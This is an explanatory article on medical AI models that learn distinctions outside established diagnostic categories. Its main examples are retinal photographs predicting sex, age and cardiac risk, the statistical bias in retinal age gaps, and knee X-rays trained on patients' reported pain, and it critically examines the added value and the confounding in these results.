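# Medical AI models that learn categories outside established diagnoses

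## What it means for a model to cut across diagnoses

Medical AI models are programs that learn from many patients' records to predict something about a new patient, such as a disease, an age or a risk of death. Most reproduce judgements that doctors already make, but a few pick up distinctions that no textbook describes. In a well-known case from 2018, a team led by Ryan Poplin at Google trained a neural network to tell whether a patient was male or female from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which eye doctors photograph to look for disease. This was the first demonstration of its kind, according to *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023). The network scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors do no better than chance at the same task, as *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific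 patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* notes.

Identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph has little clinical use by itself, because doctors can find it out without one. The result matters because retinal photographs and other medical data may contain further distinctions that doctors have missed, and some of those might not match the diseases that medicine recognises. Judging whether they match requires knowing how medicine came to define those diseases.

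### How people make a diagnostic taxonomy

A diagnostic taxonomy is an agreed system of disease categories. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which covers psychiatry. The ICD began as a list of causes of death that statisticians approved in 1893, and WHO took it over in 1948, according to *The translation into Portuguese of the 11th International Statistical Classification of Diseases*. The current version, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, and 132 countries are at some stage of adopting it, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026).

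Governments, scientific societies and individual experts submit proposals to change the ICD, and WHO has processed more than 18,000 of them. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, a new category needs both enough evidence that the condition exists and usefulness for the purposes the ICD serves. The discussion paper *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* makes a similar point about the chapter on mental disorders, where WHO gave substantial weight to clinical usefulness and to whether the categories would work worldwide, alongside scientific validity.

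Those purposes conflict. A doctor wants a diagnosis to indicate a treatment and a prognosis. Hospitals need a code for the bill, health ministries need to count deaths, and researchers need to recruit comparable patients. Counting imposes the strictest demands, as *ICD-11* (Harrison, Weber and colleagues, 2021) explains. Each condition must have exactly one place, or statisticians would count it twice, and every case must fit somewhere, so the ICD needs leftover categories such as "other specified". Stroke is hard to place because it starts in the blood vessels and damages the brain. ICD-11 moved it from diseases of the circulation, where ICD-10 had put it, to neurology, although strokes themselves had not changed.

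The categories for heart attacks changed for a different reason. ICD-10 subdivided them by the part of the heart muscle affected. ICD-11 subdivides the same patients by whether the heart trace shows a pattern called ST elevation, which helps doctors decide how urgently to reopen an artery. Harrison and colleagues also describe an effort to keep ICD-11 comparable with ICD-10, so some categories survive partly because statisticians need unbroken series. Underneath the official tree, however, WHO keeps a database of about 80,000 entries in which one condition may belong under several headings. The makers of the ICD know that diseases overlap, but they need a single tree to count them.

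### One diagnosis with several diseases, one disease with several diagnoses

Doctors diagnose asthma mainly from symptoms and breathing tests. Mepolizumab, an antibody drug, blocks a signalling protein that eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, need to multiply. In trials in 2000 and 2007, the drug lowered biological markers of asthma, but patients did not clearly improve. *Taking a Breather*, a review of such drugs, reports that investigators attributed this to choosing patients by clinical and physiological characteristics without looking at eosinophil counts. The drug was approved for eosinophilic asthma in 2015. The diagnosis of asthma had included at least two groups of patients, only one of which had the process that the drug interrupts.

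The same process also occurs under other diagnoses. In May 2025 US regulators approved mepolizumab for some patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that most often follows years of smoking. AJMC's *FDA Approves Mepolizumab as First Once-Monthly Biologic for COPD With Eosinophilic Phenotype* (2025) reports that 20 to 40% of COPD patients have eosinophilic inflammation and that this is the drug's fifth approved use in the United States. In the main trial the drug cut moderate and severe flare-ups by 21% compared with placebo. This modest effect suggests that eosinophils account for only part of the illness, even in patients who have many of them.

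In an older example, pathologists used microscopes and blood tests to link several separately named conditions, a process that took more than a century. In 1892 Johann von Mikulicz described an inflammation of the salivary glands, and in 1896 other doctors described a hard swelling under the jaw and a stony thyroid. *IgG4-related disease* reports that in 2001 researchers found raised levels of an antibody, IgG4, in patients with an autoimmune inflammation of the pancreas, and then found cells carrying that antibody in the affected tissue. *Current status of type 1 (IgG4-related) autoimmune pancreatitis* recounts that by 2003 Kamisawa and colleagues had seen the same cells and scarring in other organs and proposed a single disease of the whole body. Doctors now group conditions of the pancreas, bile ducts, thyroid and the lining of the brain under one heading, though they once thought these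 conditions unrelated, according to *IgG4-Related Kidney Disease*.

The problem is most severe in psychiatry, because the DSM defines disorders by lists of symptoms. A major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of pleasure, and 227 combinations qualify. Most items can be met in more than one way, and *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* reports 16,400 qualifying profiles when these variants are counted separately. For post-traumatic stress disorder the figure is 636,120. Any two people with depression must share at least one of the nine items, since five and five make ten. But if that item is disturbed sleep, one person may be unable to sleep while the other sleeps all day, so they may have no complaint in common. In practice, researchers counted 1,030 different profiles among 3,703 outpatients in an American treatment study,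 according to *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*.

People with the same disorder can have many different symptom profiles, and on average their symptoms are only slightly more alike than those of people with different disorders. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* compared 107,349 people across ten disorders and found an average dissimilarity of 40.5% between two people with the same disorder and 41.8% between two people with different disorders. This result concerns only symptoms, and a diagnosis that picks out a handful of them could still predict who responds to a drug.

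Genetic studies give independent evidence that diagnoses overlap. A genetic correlation of 1 between two disorders means that the same inherited variants raise the risk of both proportionally, and 0 means there is no such relation. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* cites a correlation of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and an average of 0.28 over all pairs of eleven diagnoses. A larger analysis, *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), used genetic data from 1,056,201 people with psychiatric disorders. Five shared factors explained most of the genetic variation, according to a Japanese-language summary from Nature Asia, which also cautions that most participants had European ancestry.

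The American Psychiatric Association, which owns the manual, accepts much of this criticism. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) refers to biological patterns "that cut across traditional diagnoses" and proposes a way to bring them into the manual. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists candidates for inclusion, such as "biotypes" of psychosis and a form of depression that involves inflammation. WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station, reported that the association has set no strict timetable for the next edition.

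### How a network learns from labels

A neural network learns from examples that pair an input with a label, the answer it should give. For the retinal photographs, training runs roughly like this:

1. The computer stores each photograph as numbers. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, makes 750,000 of them. The label is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.
2. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The last layer produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the patient is a woman.
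3. A formula called the loss measures the error. If the patient is a woman, the usual loss is −ln *p*, which comes to 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. For a man it is −ln(1 − *p*).
4. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Then it takes more photographs and starts again.

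Partway through its layers, the network has reduced the photograph's 750,000 pixel values to a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, which is its representation of the photograph. A feature here means one pattern in the input, or one direction in the representation, that the model responds to.

The loss depends only on *p* and the label, and has no term for blood vessels or any other part of the eye that a doctor could name. Suppose the last layer computes its score as a weighted sum, *w·h*, where *h* is the representation and *w* the list of weights. If both are rotated by the same rotation *R*, so that *h′ = Rh* and *w′ = Rw*, then *w′·h′* equals *w·h*. Every prediction and every loss stays the same, but each number in the representation now stands for a different mixture of patterns. So at this step, minimizing the loss does not favor a representation whose separate numbers match human concepts.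 Networks may still form such concepts. If the width of a vessel were the best clue to a label, training could well produce something close to a measurement of vessel width, though the loss does not require it.

Human categories enter through the labels. WHO goes further in its ICD-11 guidance, saying that AI systems trained on health data learn from observations people have already encoded in a terminology, not from raw clinical observation. That is right for a model trained on billing codes but too strong for one trained on photographs, where people have encoded only the label. Some models also train without diagnoses, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image.

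The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. If two patients with the disease score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six possible pairs of one patient from each group. The patient with the disease scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half.

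The AUC depends only on ranking, so it can make a model for a rare disease look more useful than it is. A model with an AUC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. If 1% of a population of 10,000 has the disease, that model flags 90 people who have it and 990 who do not. The AUC also does not show which clue the model relied on.

### Three claims that often run together

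Reports that AI has "found something new" in medical data can mean quite different things.

The retinal case is an example of a *known variable predicted from an unexpected signal*. The categories male and female were already familiar, but people did not expect that a model could tell them apart from a retinal photograph. Researchers use prediction studies to establish that such a signal exists and tests for shortcuts (clues that work only in the data at hand) to investigate where it comes from. They can make the signal visible to people through experiments that alter or generate images.

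A *new grouping of patients* changes the categories themselves. An algorithm may sort people with one diagnosis into clusters using only age and routine blood tests. Evidence for such a grouping has to come from repeating the clustering in other patients and, above all, from trials that test whether the groups respond differently to treatment, as mepolizumab trials did for patients grouped by eosinophil count.

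A *feature without a human name* is a pattern inside a model that nobody has yet linked to a known concept. Researchers look for these features by analyzing the model's internal representations, then test them by changing one feature and measuring the effect on the output. Such a feature may be an undiscovered sign of disease, a known sign that nobody had matched to it, or an image artifact such as a smudge on the lens.

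Any of these can occur without the others. Only a new grouping competes directly with the ICD or the DSM; a model that predicts sex, for example, doesn't change any diagnosis. An unnamed feature becomes a rival category only if someone uses it to divide patients, and someone may later find out what it measures. A model's internal categories can therefore differ widely from people's, a gap researchers call ontology mismatch, even when the model predicts an ordinary label.

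### Four explanations for a surprising signal

Suppose a model predicts from heart traces which patients will die within a year, and does so with a high AUC, but cardiologists see nothing unusual in the traces. We can look for the reason in four places.

The explanation may be biological. Scarred heart muscle conducts electricity differently, and the difference could be too slight or too spread out for a human reader to notice. Research on the retina offers some support for this kind of explanation. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports two differences that people can measure without a neural network: women's retinal photographs have higher green and blue intensities than men's, and they show a more oval optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

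A category that cuts across diagnoses may reflect the care that patients received. For example, doctors prescribe beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to people with heart disease. A model that responds to the drug's effect on an ECG is detecting a doctor's earlier decision, so its prediction may be accurate but add nothing to what the doctor already knew.

The way staff recorded the data can also produce a signal. If two hospitals have a thousand patients each and use different machines, and 80% of patients have the disease in one hospital but only 20% in the other, a model that recognises only the machine will reach an AUC of 0.80 on the pooled data. Its AUC within either hospital will be 0.5.

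Finally, the problem may be the label or the way researchers divided the data. If the records miss deaths outside hospital, the model learns to predict only deaths in hospital. If a patient's left eye is among the training photographs and the right eye among the test photographs, a network might recognise the patient and repeat the label it learned in training, a form of data leakage that inflates the test score.

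These explanations can all be true at once, each accounting for part of the signal, and no single check separates them. External validation, which tests the finished model on patients from somewhere else, will often reveal that the model relied on recognizing a machine used in a hospital with sicker patients. It is much less effective at revealing that the model relied on the effects of treatment, because cardiologists elsewhere prescribe the same drugs to similar patients.

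## Prediction studies: age, sex, heart risk and pain read from images

A high score in a prediction study shows that images contain information about some fact, such as a patient's sex, but does not show where that information comes from or whether it is new. For example, a model that predicts heart attacks may be doing little more than estimating the patient's age.

Many of these studies use retinal photographs, which are cheap and painless to take. Many also draw on UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. It photographed the retinas of tens of thousands of them and has followed their health since.

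### The Google retinal study

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, the study behind the retinal sex result, appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained their networks on photographs of 284,335 patients. About 48,000 were UK Biobank volunteers, and the rest came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. They then tested the networks on 12,026 other Biobank volunteers, who were mostly white and free of diabetes, and 999 other EyePACS patients, who were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. Each test group came from the same source as part of the training data, so neither test was external validation in the strict sense.

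The networks were a standard type for images, with 22 million adjustable weights, and the team averaged the predictions of ten of them. One model predicted yes-or-no facts. Its AUC was 0.97 for sex in both groups and 0.71 for current smoking in UK Biobank, the only group with smoking records. A second model predicted quantities such as age and blood pressure. For these, R² measures the improvement over guessing the group's average for everyone. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of that guess, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

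| Quantity | Test group | Model's average error | Error of guessing the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age | EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | UK Biobank | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
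| HbA1c | EyePACS | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

The model predicted age well but largely failed to predict HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The abstract lists the HbA1c error ("within 1.39%") alongside the error for age, so a reader who does not know the spread of HbA1c values could think the two predictions were equally good. Performance on blood pressure was in between. Predictions rose with true systolic pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the model did worst in the patients whose pressure most needs attention.

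Later work has improved the accurate predictions more than the poor ones. Prenner (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, used UK Biobank alone and reached an R² of 0.81 for age, but only 0.06 for HbA1c and 0.02 for total cholesterol. A study of 3,000 Qatari volunteers, a younger population with fewer diabetics, reached 0.34 for HbA1c but no more than 0.05 for any blood fat. Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, produced the most accurate of the recent large models for predicting age. They adapted RETFound, a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled retinal images, and reduced the average error in UK Biobank to 2.85 years. On 4,757 people from the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch health survey, the error rose to 3.35 years and R² fell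 from 0.80 to 0.66.

### Sex prediction in other hospitals

Most studies that predict sex from retinal photographs tested their models only on internal data, where AUCs typically exceed 0.95, according to a 2022 review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*. One exception is a 2021 study by Korot and colleagues, clinicians who used a Google service that designs and trains networks without requiring the user to code. They trained a model on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on other Biobank photographs, but its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

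Most of that drop came from the 108 Moorfields photographs in which disease affected the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model was right for 69.4% of these and 85.4% of the other 144. The second figure is only about a point below its score in UK Biobank, so the change of hospital and camera model had little effect on accuracy. Korot and colleagues concluded that the fovea probably carries some of the signal. That is plausible, but people with foveal disease may differ in other ways, such as age or the clarity of the lens, and the team had little information about individual Moorfields patients.

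The clinicians had also set aside 714 Biobank photographs in which specialists could not see the main structures of the retina well enough to grade them. The model still classified sex correctly in 77% of these. Some of the signal must therefore survive blur and poor lighting, which suggests that the model does not rely only on fine anatomy. This fits the colour differences that other researchers have measured between men's and women's retinas.

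Models that predict many things at once have done worse in external tests. Prenner summarises a 2020 study by Rim and colleagues, whose models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.96 on the study's own patients and 0.80 on UK Biobank. R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for age, and from 0.57 to 0.09 for haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells.

The success in predicting haematocrit is suspect because men have more red cells than women on average, so a model that can tell the sexes apart will predict haematocrit fairly well even if the retina shows no trace of it. The Qatari team tested directly for this kind of substitution with testosterone. Trained on both sexes, their model predicted testosterone levels with an R² of 0.54, or 0.48 when they halved the number of people to allow a fair comparison. When they trained separate models on women and men, R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04, which showed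 that nearly all of the original model's apparent ability to predict testosterone had come from recognising sex. Age prediction held up under the same test, with an R² of 0.89 for women and 0.86 for men.

### How much of the heart-risk signal is age and sex

The same doubt applies to the most ambitious claim in the Google study. Poplin and colleagues found that the retina carries information on several risk factors, then trained a model to predict major cardiac events within five years from the photograph. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average, so events were rare. The test group had nearly 12,000 people with no earlier cardiac event, and 105 of them had one within the five years. The team compared predictions from the photograph with those from single risk factors, from five factors together, and from SCORE, a European risk calculator that doctors already use.

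| Information used to predict a cardiac event | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| BMI | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Sex | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Current smoking | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| All five factors | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| All five factors and photograph | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| SCORE | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
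| SCORE and photograph | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |

Adding the photograph to the five factors raised their AUC by 0.01, and adding it to SCORE did not raise the AUC at all. These results are more informative than the usually quoted comparison of the photograph alone (0.70) with SCORE (0.72), in which a single picture nearly matches a calculator that needs a blood test.

If SCORE and the photograph were independent predictors, combining them should give an AUC of roughly 0.78, but the combination stayed at 0.72. The estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among people who have an event and people who do not. The AUC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. SCORE's AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.82, and the photograph's 0.70 to about 0.74. If the two scores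 are independent within each group, their best combination has *d* = √(0.82² + 0.74²), or about 1.11, which gives the AUC of 0.78. By this estimate, SCORE already contained nearly all the information in the photograph that helped to predict cardiac events.

The obvious explanation is that the network estimated age, sex, blood pressure and smoking from the retina, as the same team had just shown it could, and that these estimates provided most of the information about risk. The table cannot prove this, because with 105 events the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a small contribution from something new. Poplin and colleagues called for larger datasets for this reason. But they based their conclusion that retinal images may hold novel signals for better risk prediction on the network's ability to predict risk at all, and the combined rows give that conclusion very little support.

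A retinal photograph could be useful even if it gave doctors no new information. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed to calculate a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol values were missing. A retinal estimate might replace the blood test when it is missing. Age and sex, however, are on every patient's record, so a fair comparison must still include them in the competing model.

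An added-value test makes that comparison properly:

1. Researchers list the facts that a clinic already has, at least age and sex and preferably the inputs of a standard risk calculator, and use the measured values.
2. They fit one model with these facts alone and a second with the image score added.
3. They apply both models to patients who played no part in training and calculate the difference in AUC for the same patients, with a confidence interval for the difference itself. Two separate intervals that overlap do not settle whether one model is better.
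4. They repeat the comparison on patients from another place.

It is hard for a new marker to raise AUC by much. By the formula above, a completely independent marker with an AUC of 0.60 would lift a calculator from 0.72 to only about 0.74. Researchers therefore often also report the hazard ratio, which measures how much the rate of events changes with the image score among people who are alike on the known factors. A hazard ratio clearly different from 1 suggests that the score carries some further information, and the change in AUC shows how much that information improves the ranking of patients. Researchers can also compare people matched on a known factor. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) matched people who had glaucoma to healthy people of similar age and still found AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 for the disease.

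### Retinal heart-risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have more events and better comparisons, and they broadly repeat the pattern in the Google table. Predictions from the photograph are about as accurate as those from a risk calculator, and adding the photograph to the calculator improves its predictions slightly.

Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, studied Scottish patients with type 2 diabetes, whose retinas the health service photographs every year. Their test group of 1,241 people had 288 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths within ten years. The retinal score and the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American risk calculator, both reached an AUC of 0.697. The two scores overlapped largely but not completely. They correlated at 0.66, and the retinal score kept a hazard ratio of 1.03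 for each percentage point of predicted risk after adjustment for the calculator and a genetic risk score.

Adding both the retinal and genetic scores to the clinical score gave an AUC of 0.728. The genetic score alone reached 0.575 and was almost uncorrelated with the clinical score, so by the same rough formula those two together would reach about 0.71. The retinal photograph would then add less than 0.02.

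Syed and colleagues also compared photographs taken up to three years apart. The fifth of patients whose retinal risk rose fastest later had events at 1.54 times the rate of the others. The design is attractive because sex does not change between two photographs and everyone ages at the same speed. Age could still affect the result, though, because cardiovascular risk climbs more steeply in older people. The patients whose risk rose fastest may have been older, and the published comparison does not adjust for age.

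A Chinese team tested the added value of image-based predictions on a larger scale. In *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate an American Heart Association score based on diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, BMI, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure. The network's estimates had a correlation of only 0.28 with the true scores. The team then followed 24,612 UK Biobank volunteers who had no cardiovascular disease at the start, 2,428 of whom developed it over about twelve years.

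Their hazard ratios show most directly how much of the retinal signal is age and sex. Before adjustment, people with a retinal score one standard deviation higher had a 38% lower rate of cardiovascular disease (a hazard ratio of 0.62). After adjustment for age, sex, income, ethnicity, education and drinking, the rate was 14% lower (0.86), and after further adjustment for the heart association's score it was 10% lower (0.90). Hazard ratios multiply, so they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, on which the first adjustment removed about two thirds of the association. The result for death from any cause is almost the same. Income and education account for some of that two thirds, but age is by far the most likely main cause.

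In the study by Zhao and colleagues, adding the retinal score to the heart association's score made very little practical difference. It changed the C-index by 0.001 for cardiovascular disease and 0.002 for death. The C-index, a measure similar to the AUC but used in follow-up studies, is roughly the chance that, of two people, the one who falls ill first had the higher predicted risk. Both changes were statistically significant, but with so many participants, an effect of almost any size can be. The team also reports that the retinal score alone discriminates about as well as the established tools, with a C-index of 0.703 for cardiovascular disease. But every model in that comparison included age and sex, so most of the 0.703 cannot be attributed to the photograph. The team did no external validation.

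Reti-CVD, a retinal risk score from the South Korean company Mediwhale, is already a commercial product. It was trained on retinal photographs paired with CT scans that measured calcium in the heart's arteries, according to *Waist Circumference Modifies the Association Between a Deep Learning-Derived Retinal Biomarker*. Calcium there is a physical sign of artery disease, so this label is closer to the disease process than a lifestyle score is. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, a 2026 review, reports a hazard ratio of 1.41 in about 48,000 UK Biobank participants after adjustment for QRISK3, the standard British risk calculator. That is a stronger independent association than Zhao and colleagues found, although the two scores use different scales. The gain in ranking patients was again small. According to the review, the score is most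 promising for people whose calculated ten-year risk is between 7.5 and 10%, where doctors are unsure whether to treat and a little extra information could settle the decision.

### The retinal age gap

If a model estimates from a retinal image that a 60-year-old is 65, the model may be wrong, or the person's retina may have aged faster than most. Researchers who take the second possibility seriously call predicted age minus actual age the retinal age gap. This gap is the closest thing in this section to a new category, because it would divide people of the same age into fast and slow agers, which no diagnostic manual does.

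The retinal age gap does predict some outcomes. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* reports that Zhu and colleagues, using UK Biobank, found a 2% higher rate of death from any cause for each additional year of gap, after adjustment for other risk factors (confidence interval 0 to 3%). A five-year gap would then mean a rate about 10% higher. *Central retinal volume derived from optical coherence tomography as a potential predictor* notes that the gap was associated with deaths from other causes but not with cardiovascular deaths. This is odd, because the retina is so rich in blood vessels. *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk* reports a 4% higher risk of stroke per year of gap, based on 282 strokes among 35,304 people, with a confidence interval that also starts at zero. Another group trained a model called eyeAge on American EyePACS photographs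 and applied it to UK Biobank. *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis* gives eyeAge's hazard ratio for death as 1.026, even after adjustment for an age estimate from blood tests.

These associations are weak but fairly consistent. The gap itself, however, has a bias that follows from the way models learn. Suppose a model makes the best possible prediction from what the photograph contains, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error. Its errors are then uncorrelated with its predictions, because any correlation would be a pattern that the model could have used to do better. It follows that the covariance of predicted and actual age equals the variance of predicted age, which is R² times the variance of actual age. If average predicted age rises with actual age in a straight line, the slope of that line is exactly R²:

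average predicted age = mean age + R² × (actual age − mean age)

When a photograph is ambiguous, the safest guess is closer to the group's mean age, so the model tends to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. The Google study reported an R² of 0.74 for UK Biobank, where the mean age was 56.9. With those values, a 69-year-old gets a predicted age of about 66 on average, and a 45-year-old about 48. The typical 69-year-old therefore has a gap of −3 years and the typical 45-year-old a gap of +3, although neither is ageing unusually.

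This bias matters in mortality studies because older people die at higher rates and have lower gaps between predicted and actual age. Without adjustment for age, a large gap could even appear to protect people. Most researchers include actual age in their statistical model, which removes the linear part of the bias, so this artifact does not fully explain the published links with mortality. Trofimova and colleagues corrected the gap itself by fitting a line, predicted age = α × actual age + β, and replacing each prediction with (prediction − β)/α before subtracting actual age.

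The correction can change whether a person appears to be ageing fast or slowly. In the example, α is 0.74 and β is about 14.8. A 45-year-old with a predicted age of 47 has an uncorrected gap of +2 years, but the corrected prediction is 43.5, which makes the gap −1.5. For a 69-year-old with a predicted age of 70, the correction increases the gap from +1 to +5.6 years. Telling patients their uncorrected retinal age will therefore tend to worry younger people and reassure older ones.

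A perfect age predictor (R² = 1) would leave no gap between predicted and actual age. Training reduces this gap as far as it can, whether the gap comes from a prematurely aged blood vessel or a smudged lens. A model that predicts age better therefore does not necessarily measure ageing better, and past some point it could measure it worse. Outside evidence is needed to establish whether today's gaps reflect ageing.

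Trofimova and colleagues collected more of this evidence than anyone before them, and it is mixed. A higher corrected gap was associated with smoking, higher blood sugar, inflammation and slower reactions, as expected of ageing, but each association was small. In women, the gap was 0.6 years higher after menopause than before. Common inherited variants accounted for about 28% of the variation in the gap, and the strongest genetic signals also appeared in the Rotterdam data. Researchers in the earlier eyeAge study had reduced the activity of the fly version of their leading gene, and the flies lost their vision more slowly with age.

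But one of the strongest genetic signals in the 2026 study is in OCA2, a gene for eye pigmentation. The photograph's colour and brightness also correlated more closely with the model's internal values than with age. The model may therefore predict a higher age for some people because of their colouring. Since colouring is inherited, heritability alone cannot show that the gap between predicted and actual age measures ageing. The gap also varies between places. The predicted age of the Rotterdam participants was almost two years below their actual age on average, and Trofimova and colleagues could not tell whether these participants were healthier or a different camera was responsible. Two years is about half the gap's standard deviation, enough to change whether many people are classed as older or younger than their actual age.

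Adding the retinal age gap to age, sex and the usual cardiovascular risk factors significantly improved the ranking of people by their risk of death, and in the full sample also by their risk of having a stroke or developing COPD. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the improvement was small and not significant, and most of the predictive power came from the classical risk factors. Trofimova and colleagues correctly point out that strong predictors such as age leave little room for anything else to raise the C-index. The people in these studies are also a selected group. The team discarded the worst quarter of the photographs, and since some eye diseases reduce photograph quality, this may have removed a disproportionate number of people in poor health.

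### Training on patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade

The labels for the retinal networks came from dates of birth, blood tests, scans and hospital records. A study of knees instead used patients' own reports of pain as the label, and obtained a measure of disease that differs from the one radiologists use.

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which rates visible damage to the joint. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. Its grades match patients' pain poorly, since many people with little visible damage are in pain and some with a lot of damage are not. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers concluded that the extra pain came from factors outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation.

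In 2021 Pierson and colleagues tested that conclusion with X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain score that the patient had reported for the knee shown, on a scale where 100 means no pain, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Such a model would usually be trained on radiologists' grades instead. According to National Academies slides on the study, those grades are easy to obtain because every hospital stores X-rays with the radiologist's reading, while X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of pain are much harder to find.

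Black patients in the test group had pain scores 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The difference was 9.7 points among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same predicted pain score, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's prediction for 43%. The grade accounted for 16% of the gap between poorer and richer patients, and the prediction for 32%. For the gap by education, the grade accounted for 8% and the prediction for 30%.

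The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. They are accurate enough to study differences between groups, but would be a poor guide to how much pain any one patient has.

A more serious objection is that the network could have predicted pain by recognising race. Networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, and Black patients in the training data had more pain, so predicting more pain for them would have lowered the network's error. Adjusting for its score would then shrink the racial gap in pain even if the score measured nothing about the knees. Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, and did so better than the radiologists' grade. Race therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the 43%.

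Another of their experiments addresses this objection better, although they ran it for a different purpose. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn a link between being Black and being in pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on a racially diverse group of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the training data, and they may be right, since some painful features may be more common in Black patients' knees. Some of the difference could also come from the networks recognizing race. A fifth is therefore the more cautious estimate of how much of the gap is explained by features of the knee that the standard grade misses.

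An X-ray that predicts knee pain might show a consequence of the pain as well as its cause, because years of pain change how people walk and how much they use a leg, which could alter the bone. The stronger conclusion in the slides, that the pain is in the knee if the image predicts it, therefore goes too far. Pierson and colleagues also don't know which features the network used. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade and the other signs that radiologists routinely record accounted for 73% of the variation in its score, and no one has yet identified what accounts for the rest.

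A network trained on the same X-rays but with radiologists' grades as labels would have learned to reproduce the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, including its omissions, and researchers would have counted any departure from the scale as an error. Training on patients' reported pain allowed the network to rate a feature as severe because it was associated with pain. The pain label also depends on human choices, since someone decided which activities the questionnaire would ask about, but it reflects patients' reports more than radiologists' judgments. Heart-risk scores from retinal images depend on a similar choice of label. Networks trained to predict the heart association's checklist score, calcium in the arteries or later heart attacks will classify some people differently.

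The choice of label could affect who gets knee surgery. Patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. Black patients in the study were less likely to have knee surgery and about twice as likely to take opioids. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. When they replaced the radiologists' grade with the network's score, keeping the total number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They had no data on whether surgery would have helped the additional patients.

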